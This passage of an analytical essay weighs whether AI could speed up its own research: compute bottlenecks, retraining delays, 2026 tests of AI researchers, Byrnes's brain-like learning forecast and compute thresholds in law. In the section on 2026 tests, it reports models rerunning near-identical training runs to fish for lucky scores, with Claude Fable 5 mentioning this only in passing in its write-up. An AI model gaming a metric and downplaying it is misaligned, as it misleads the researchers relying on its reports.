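| ρ | Elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − ρ) | Fastest possible pace |
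|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 times today's |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 0 | 1 | no limit |

Davidson and Houlden's model uses the last row. Erdil and Barnett cite an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, and say this would end the loop after less than 1 OOM of improvement. They also observe that programming tools have automated much of researchers' work without dramatically accelerating science. They admit this evidence is poor and that nobody has a good estimate for AI research itself.

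In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calls this the best objection to the loop and gives several replies. Studies of manufacturing cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, but AI could multiply research work by many thousands. The studies also measure what happens when a firm adds workers, not when its workers become smarter or think faster. And an AI company whose algorithms become twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments of the same kind on the same chips, so the supply of experiments wouldn't be constant.

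A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that more efficient algorithms don't make more of those experiments possible. Davidson points out that such experiments have become rarer over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet progress didn't slow. This is a good point, but larger training runs also increased the benefits of the transformer, which could have hidden a slowdown in the discovery of new methods.

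Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, compute would barely limit progress at first but could become a serious constraint after a few orders of magnitude. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware.

Attempts to measure how easily researchers can substitute for compute in AI research have been inconclusive. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates this with two models. In the basic model, the two substitute for each other easily. In the second, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity of substitution is near zero, so extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective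 Altruism Forum, gives compute two-thirds of the weight in research and finds returns below 1. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, reducing the weight of cognitive work from a half to a third lowers r from 1.2 to 0.8, all else equal.

The objection should weaken as training approaches human efficiency. Hardware that performs 10^21 FLOP/s delivers about 3 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, enough for three training runs of 10^28 FLOP or more than 30,000 of 10^24. Once training is nearly as efficient as human learning, researchers could therefore test thousands of complete systems a year. At the start, they could test only three and would have to rely on what they learned from much smaller models. If the best methods for small models work poorly for large ones, the first orders of magnitude of efficiency gains would be the hardest to achieve.

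### Whether retraining would hold it back

Most improvements to training help only once somebody trains a new model with them. On the same hardware, a training run of 10^28 FLOP takes nearly four months, during which software in the median run doubles 11 times. The improved workers meant to make the discoveries behind those doublings would still be in training. Some improvements, such as better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways to run a finished model, take effect without retraining.

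Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. Suppose the pace of progress would double after five doublings of software efficiency. Developers could use a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute, and so in half the time. Progress would still accelerate, but its pace would take about 20% longer to double.

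That calculation assumes that training runs have already been getting shorter for some time. Forethought also modeled a company that automates research suddenly, while a training run still takes 100 days. In one case, an explosion that would last 5 months without retraining lasts 16 months with it, or 10 months if the first run takes 30 days. These simulations set no limit on software progress and count the explosion as complete when software becomes infinitely good, so only the comparison between them is informative. They suggest that retraining could double or triple an explosion's length but wouldn't prevent one.

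The delay could be a bigger problem for the median run. The assumption of five doublings corresponds to an r of about 2.5. At an r of 1.2, doubling the pace would take 20 doublings at the initial rate of acceleration, and r falls below 1 long before that. Since nearly all the speed comes from the initial push, much depends on whether a company can keep using its first generation of AI researchers productively while it trains the second.

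### What AI researchers achieved in 2026

The model starts with AI that can replace every researcher at a company. In 2026, several groups tested how close AI was to that. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two AI models to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each AI had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

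On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but its method slowed training. When compared over similar training times, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up.

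Newer models did better, but their training data had probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement it but gave up after several failed experiments. So carrying out a good idea was difficult even for models that didn't have to think of it. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

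Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on research that has no fixed score to improve. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days for each, $3,000 to run the model, and GPU time. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

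The AI did all the engineering, which included running hundreds of experiments, repairing crashing GPU servers and compiling finished papers. Its judgement was much worse. In one project it planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. In both projects, it gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours because of small, weak experiments, and finished with more than half its money unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, but the AI responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

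Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. It is also hard to tell whether a weak paper's idea or its execution was at fault. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark from October, addresses this by giving the AI a scientist's research direction and testing only how well the AI pursues it. In November, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reported that five models had fallen short of the target on a new set of 25 machine-learning research problems. Each model had 12 hours and had to design its own experiments and measures of success.

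AI does much better when someone else has defined success. Kirgis and colleagues cite a project in which AI agents beat the human baseline at training a small language model quickly. Training efficiency is just as easy to score, so AI might speed up a long series of small efficiency gains well before it can find a new kind of learning algorithm. But Owen and Bye's task also had a score to improve, and the models still made little progress without an idea to start from.

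The companies describe similar strengths. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller OpenAI model from a fairly vague prompt. It also reports that Anthropic thinks Claude can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach. According to Research & Development World, the evaluation organisation METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't make fully automated AI research possible.

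Davidson and Houlden's main model leaves out this long middle stage, when AI does most but not all of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) warns that a shortage of human labour could then hold progress back. For this reason, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI. More efficient AI does more research per unit of compute, while more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Efficiency alone helps less and less if every project still has to wait for human work.

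The work left to people limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI finished its part of every project instantly and people still had to do a quarter of the original work, research could go at most four times as fast. For the eightfold speed-up in the median run, people could do no more than an eighth. Anthropic said in June that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about research direction. But a few decisions can take up a large part of a project's time, so people could still be doing more than an eighth of the work. The decisions they keep for themselves are also probably the hardest to hand over.

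## A sudden discovery of brain-like learning, and limits on compute

Most forecasts assume that training becomes more efficient through many separate improvements. Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn as the brain does, expects most of the gain to come from one discovery. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he predicts that a small group will find a learning algorithm very different from the one behind language models. He thinks that within about two years of first looking relevant, the algorithm would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. Governments that watch only for enormous training runs would never notice the algorithm.

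### From the cortex to a gaming GPU

The human cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes takes this uniformity as a sign that one learning algorithm runs throughout. The algorithm has to be fairly simple, because its design fits in the genome. It is also very general, since people with the same kind of brain invented farming, science and rockets, none of which had much to do with life on the African savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, and no simulation based on them has any practical use today. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet.

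He loosely guesses that brain-like AI is 5 to 25 years away. But once such a system can do anything impressive, he expects only 0 to 30 person-years of further research before superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models, puts the same gap at millions of person-years.

He expects so little further work because a brain-like learner couldn't take the shortcut of imitating human text, which quickly gives language models useful abilities long before they can do without it. A brain-like system would have to build its own understanding from nothing, as AlphaZero did with chess and Go. Any flaw that could keep it from surpassing people would probably also have kept it from doing impressive work. Once it did such work, developers could give it more neurons, run it faster and make copies.

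Byrnes guesses that one gaming GPU could train a human-level system, which he also describes as using a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. He is referring to GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so his guess comes to about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. That is a fiftieth of the usual lifetime figure and close to the low end of Carlsmith's range.

A fast gaming GPU performs very roughly 10^14 FLOP/s in the number formats used for training, and an H100, a chip made for data centres, about 10^15. At full speed, training would take:

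| Hardware | 2 × 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One gaming GPU | 6 years | 320 years |
| Ten H100s | 23 days | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 6 hours | 12 days |

Byrnes thinks training might take many months on a single gaming GPU, but he expects researchers to use about ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. That roughly matches the middle column. With the usual lifetime figure, ten H100s would need more than three years, and finishing in a couple of weeks would take about a thousand. His forecast therefore depends on the brain's computation being near the bottom of the plausible range, or on ways of reducing computation that aren't available to a growing child. He expects some of these, because a machine could learn from many experiences in parallel and skip much of what takes up a person's time.

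A small company could afford training even at the higher figure of 10^24 FLOP. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, commenting on *Foom & Doom 1*, estimates that 3 × 10^23 FLOP cost about $200,000 in 2025 and will cost about $30,000 five years later. At the 2025 price, 10^24 FLOP would cost roughly $670,000.

### Why nobody has found it

Paul Christiano's writing on AI progress suggests the objection that if a far better method existed, somebody would already have found it. Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies seldom make sudden leaps that could have come years earlier. He offers a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat in 2025. These are weak parallels, because nobody was spending billions of dollars a year looking for those inventions. The cortex is better evidence, since it shows that there is at least one powerful learning algorithm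 that people can't yet write down.

But engineers might already have discovered what the cortex does without recognising it. One commenter quotes Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, as writing that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The same commenter observes that several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well but not much better, which suggests that scale matters more than design. Another commenter, who has modelled the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, thinks that the cortex and the transformer both build a predictive model of the world in roughly the same way. On this view, language models lack something that other parts of the brain supply, and developers might be able to add it without starting again.

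Byrnes doubts that they could. He thinks AI researchers already know about and use the other components that would help, such as learning from rewards and from prediction errors.

### Whether it would arrive all at once

Greenblatt accepts that a very different method might exist, but expects an inefficient version to come first. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, somebody will train a less efficient system on a much larger cluster and use it to automate large parts of AI research. An early version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime to match top experts, or 10^27 FLOP if a lifetime takes 10^24. Researchers would then have to remove that factor of 1,000 gradually.

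He also questions the comparison with AlphaZero. Go programs spent years passing through the range of human skill, and early ones benefited from imitating people. Based on an earlier version of DeepMind's program, he estimates that going from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best player takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. Byrnes had described this step as needing very little extra work. That could still be true of the programming, but a small group with ten chips might not have enough compute.

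A simple core doesn't guarantee quick development either. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet developers needed years of research to build today's models. Another commenter adds that evolution works by small steps, each useful on its own, so the brain's algorithm probably combines many innovations. Researchers might find a few, build something expensive or mediocre, and take years to find the rest. A third commenter replies that copying differs from inventing. Inventors developed the steam engine from cruder working machines, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

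Byrnes accepts that there may be a long period of poor results, but he expects it to come before the system begins to do impressive things that language models can't. His prediction is therefore compatible with almost any amount of preparatory work, and slow progress in brain-like AI today is little evidence of whether he is right.

Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance to the extreme scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 H100s, or their equivalent, goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-resourced group has powerful AI. He gives about 10% to a milder surprise, in which a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress happens before AI can fully automate AI research. These are personal judgements, and he calls the 3% unstable, but the gap between them illustrates how someone can take new paradigms seriously and still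 doubt that one would need almost no compute.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It estimates the wait for a new paradigm with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last comparable advance was *a* years ago, then

chance of waiting more than *t* years = *a* ÷ (*a* + *t*)

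The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the median wait for something as important is nine years, with a 25% chance of it arriving within three. Taking 2010 as the start of modern deep learning gives a median of sixteen years and a 25% chance within about five. The rule's only input is a start date, and the answer depends on which date is chosen, but both medians fall within Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years.

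The essay disagrees with him and argues that progress would follow the existing trend, without a jump from obscurity. In the past, new paradigms let developers keep gaining from scale after an old method had stopped improving. The companies already have large clusters, so they could adopt a new method quickly and continue from roughly where language models left off.

Brain-like learning might also need more compute than Byrnes expects. At the top of Carlsmith's range, a lifetime of brain computation is 10^26 FLOP, which would take ten H100s over 300 years. Cannell's worry about memory bandwidth applies as well. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* concludes from this that nobody with just a GPU or two will do anything dangerous. Byrnes replies that compute trends for language models are irrelevant to a different algorithm. He is right, but that gives no reason to think brain-like learning would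 need little compute. For that, he relies on his own reading of what the brain computes.

### Language models and the missing core

Language models might also make the new algorithm unnecessary by reaching superintelligence first. Byrnes believes they never will, whatever training or tools developers add. He doesn't expect them to discover the new algorithm either, and says it would make little difference to his concerns if they did. The tests in which AI models failed to invent a new training method somewhat support that expectation. AI models' mathematical results in 2026 are much harder for him to explain.

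In 2025, Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, to show that a discovery can stay hidden despite a million-dollar prize. An Anthropic mathematician and the company's AI, Claude, proved the hypothesis in November 2026. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) refers to AI proofs of the generalised Riemann hypothesis and of "problems of similar stature". The example still supports Byrnes's claim that valuable ideas can stay hidden, since nobody found a proof for 167 years. But it counts against his claim that language models lack the core of intelligence, because a language model helped to find the proof.

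Before the autumn's proofs, Byrnes had explained earlier results in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (Byrnes, 2026). He argues that language models get most of their abilities from imitating human text, and that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers mostly teaches them when to use reasoning steps they already know. Such models should do best where there are human ideas to copy and a reliable way to check answers, and mathematics offers both. He also regards the new results as small additions to a large body of human work. Mathematicians with the right background could quickly follow the AI solution he had studied most closely. By contrast, people took about two centuries to get from the beginnings of number theory to the Langlands program, a network of conjectures that connects distant parts of mathematics.

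In August, the mathematician Timothy Gowers called OpenAI's solutions to ten major problems extraordinarily impressive in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026). But he reasoned that language models were not yet better than people at every part of mathematics, because their speed would then have produced many more results. He expected this assessment to become outdated quickly, and it did. By December, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, introducing Braverman's essay, was describing a "post-superhuman-theorem-prover world". He thought deciding which mathematics is interesting and worth doing was one of the last roles left for human mathematicians.

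So language models can do original reasoning that generations of experts tried and failed to do. Byrnes can still object that the models use concepts people invented, work on questions people chose, and have never built a new field from nothing. This is a much narrower limitation than lacking the core of intelligence, and most competent adults share it. Ordinary adult competence is the relevant standard for the argument from human learning.

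Other results concern learning in unfamiliar situations, where the human advantage once looked largest. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive environments without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. The model also used fewer actions than the median human. This is direct evidence against the idea that language models can't figure out anything new. The gap between the scores also shows how much a model's performance can depend on whether it keeps its earlier reasoning.

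However, these environments are short, and Byrnes's claim is mainly about figuring things out over long periods. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026) argues, for example, that imitating others can't teach a system to keep learning. A commenter objected that Byrnes defined continual learning too narrowly, and pointed to work by the company Sakana on updating a model instantly from a document. Even if a model can absorb one document this way, many such updates may not add up to years of growing expertise.

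Byrnes admits that his view is hard to turn into predictions about what language models will do. *Foom & Doom 1* does contain one concrete test, which is that he expects them never to found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. In *My AGI safety research* (4 December 2026), he repeated that the brain's learning algorithm is different from language models and more powerful. But his view allows for a great deal, even a language model proving the Riemann hypothesis, and each new success by language models leaves less that only a brain-like algorithm could explain. His forecast about compute could still be right. Even if language models reach human ability using 10^26 FLOP, someone may later find an algorithm that needs 10^22.

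### A fixed limit and a falling requirement

Matthew Barnett argues against a long pause on large training runs. Such a pause caps the compute used in training, so it works only while dangerous systems need more than the cap, and researchers can keep improving their methods below it. If the compute needed for a dangerous system falls towards 10^24 FLOP, Barnett argues, the pause will fail, because preventing runs that small would take far more intrusive enforcement than watching a few giant data centres. His argument does not depend on a sudden discovery or a brain-like algorithm.

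Most legal thresholds are higher than that. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, use 10^26. These laws require measures such as safety plans and incident reports but don't forbid large runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a much stricter draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, place those above 10^22 under oversight, and require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s.

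| Threshold | Where it applies | Human lifetimes at 10^24 FLOP | H100s that reach it in a year at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | California, New York | 100 | 3,200 |
| 10^25 | EU, systemic risk | 10 | 320 |
| 10^24 | Draft treaty, ban | 1 | 32 |
| 10^22 | Draft treaty, oversight | 0.01 | less than 1 |

The American thresholds already miss capable models, since most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The draft treaty would stop the kind of run Barnett has in mind, which would be just over its limit. It would not require Byrnes's ten H100s to be registered, and his training run would be barely large enough for oversight.

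Regulators could respond by lowering the thresholds. The AI Act already requires the European Commission to amend its threshold when necessary, for example because algorithms have improved. But if training efficiency improved threefold a year and a regulator lowered a limit of 10^26 FLOP at the same rate, the limit would reach 10^24 after about four years and 10^22 after about eight. By then, inspectors would have to find out what people do with individual chips. Lowering the limit would therefore work for some years, but each reduction would require closer surveillance of more people.

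Another response is to restrict research on algorithms as well. The draft treaty would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Byrnes thinks governments have almost no chance of controlling this work, because the researchers he worries about experiment with very small models and publish their results freely. He recalls that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, which spread anyway, and that the restrictions were later found unconstitutional. He adds that campaigns against language models may even help researchers looking for a replacement, who can present their work as the safer alternative. A treaty could still deter large companies, which employ many people who might report a violation.

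Limits on compute might slow research without a ban on ideas. If Barnett and Erdil are right that AI research needs plenty of compute for experiments, a strict limit would also slow the fall in compute requirements that Barnett expects to make the limit ineffective. At the pace Patel and Han measured in small runs, a requirement of 10^26 FLOP would take ten years to fall to 10^24, or four years if requirements fell threefold a year. But a limit on the size of each run still lets developers run thousands of small experiments, so it restricts research much less than a limit on the total number of chips.

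Better algorithms also help those who have the most compute. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in 2023 that when efficiency improves, more people can afford a given capability, but large developers can use the same improvement to train more capable models. Large developers would therefore usually reach dangerous capabilities first, which gives governments time to learn about a threat and prepare defences before smaller groups can reproduce it. This is a good reason to regulate the largest developers even when thresholds are imperfect. But the argument doesn't apply to a pause that keeps companies below 10^24 FLOP, because they can't use their extra chips to train something stronger, and their lead over small groups shrinks.

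Some researchers expect training compute to stay high enough for governments to monitor. Greenblatt expects new methods to work first on large clusters, which implies that compute will be high enough in at least the early years. His hypothetical system with a thousandth of the brain's efficiency would take 10^27 FLOP, well above every threshold in the table. Going beyond human ability could also take much more compute. If the 30- to 300-fold increase he estimates for Go applied more generally, a method that needed 10^24 FLOP to match a skilled adult would need 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 to go far beyond the best people. That whole range exceeds the European threshold, and its upper end also exceeds the American ones.

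A small developer would also have few chips to run its finished model on. If each copy needs 10^15 FLOP/s to work at human speed, the 32 H100s that trained the model in a year could run only 32 copies, while a company with 10^21 FLOP/s could run a million. Governments could then keep some control by tracking large clusters, even if training took little compute. But this works only if the model stays with its developer. Anyone who stole or downloaded the weights could run copies on other chips, and if Byrnes is right that one gaming GPU is enough for each copy, millions of suitable machines are already in private homes.
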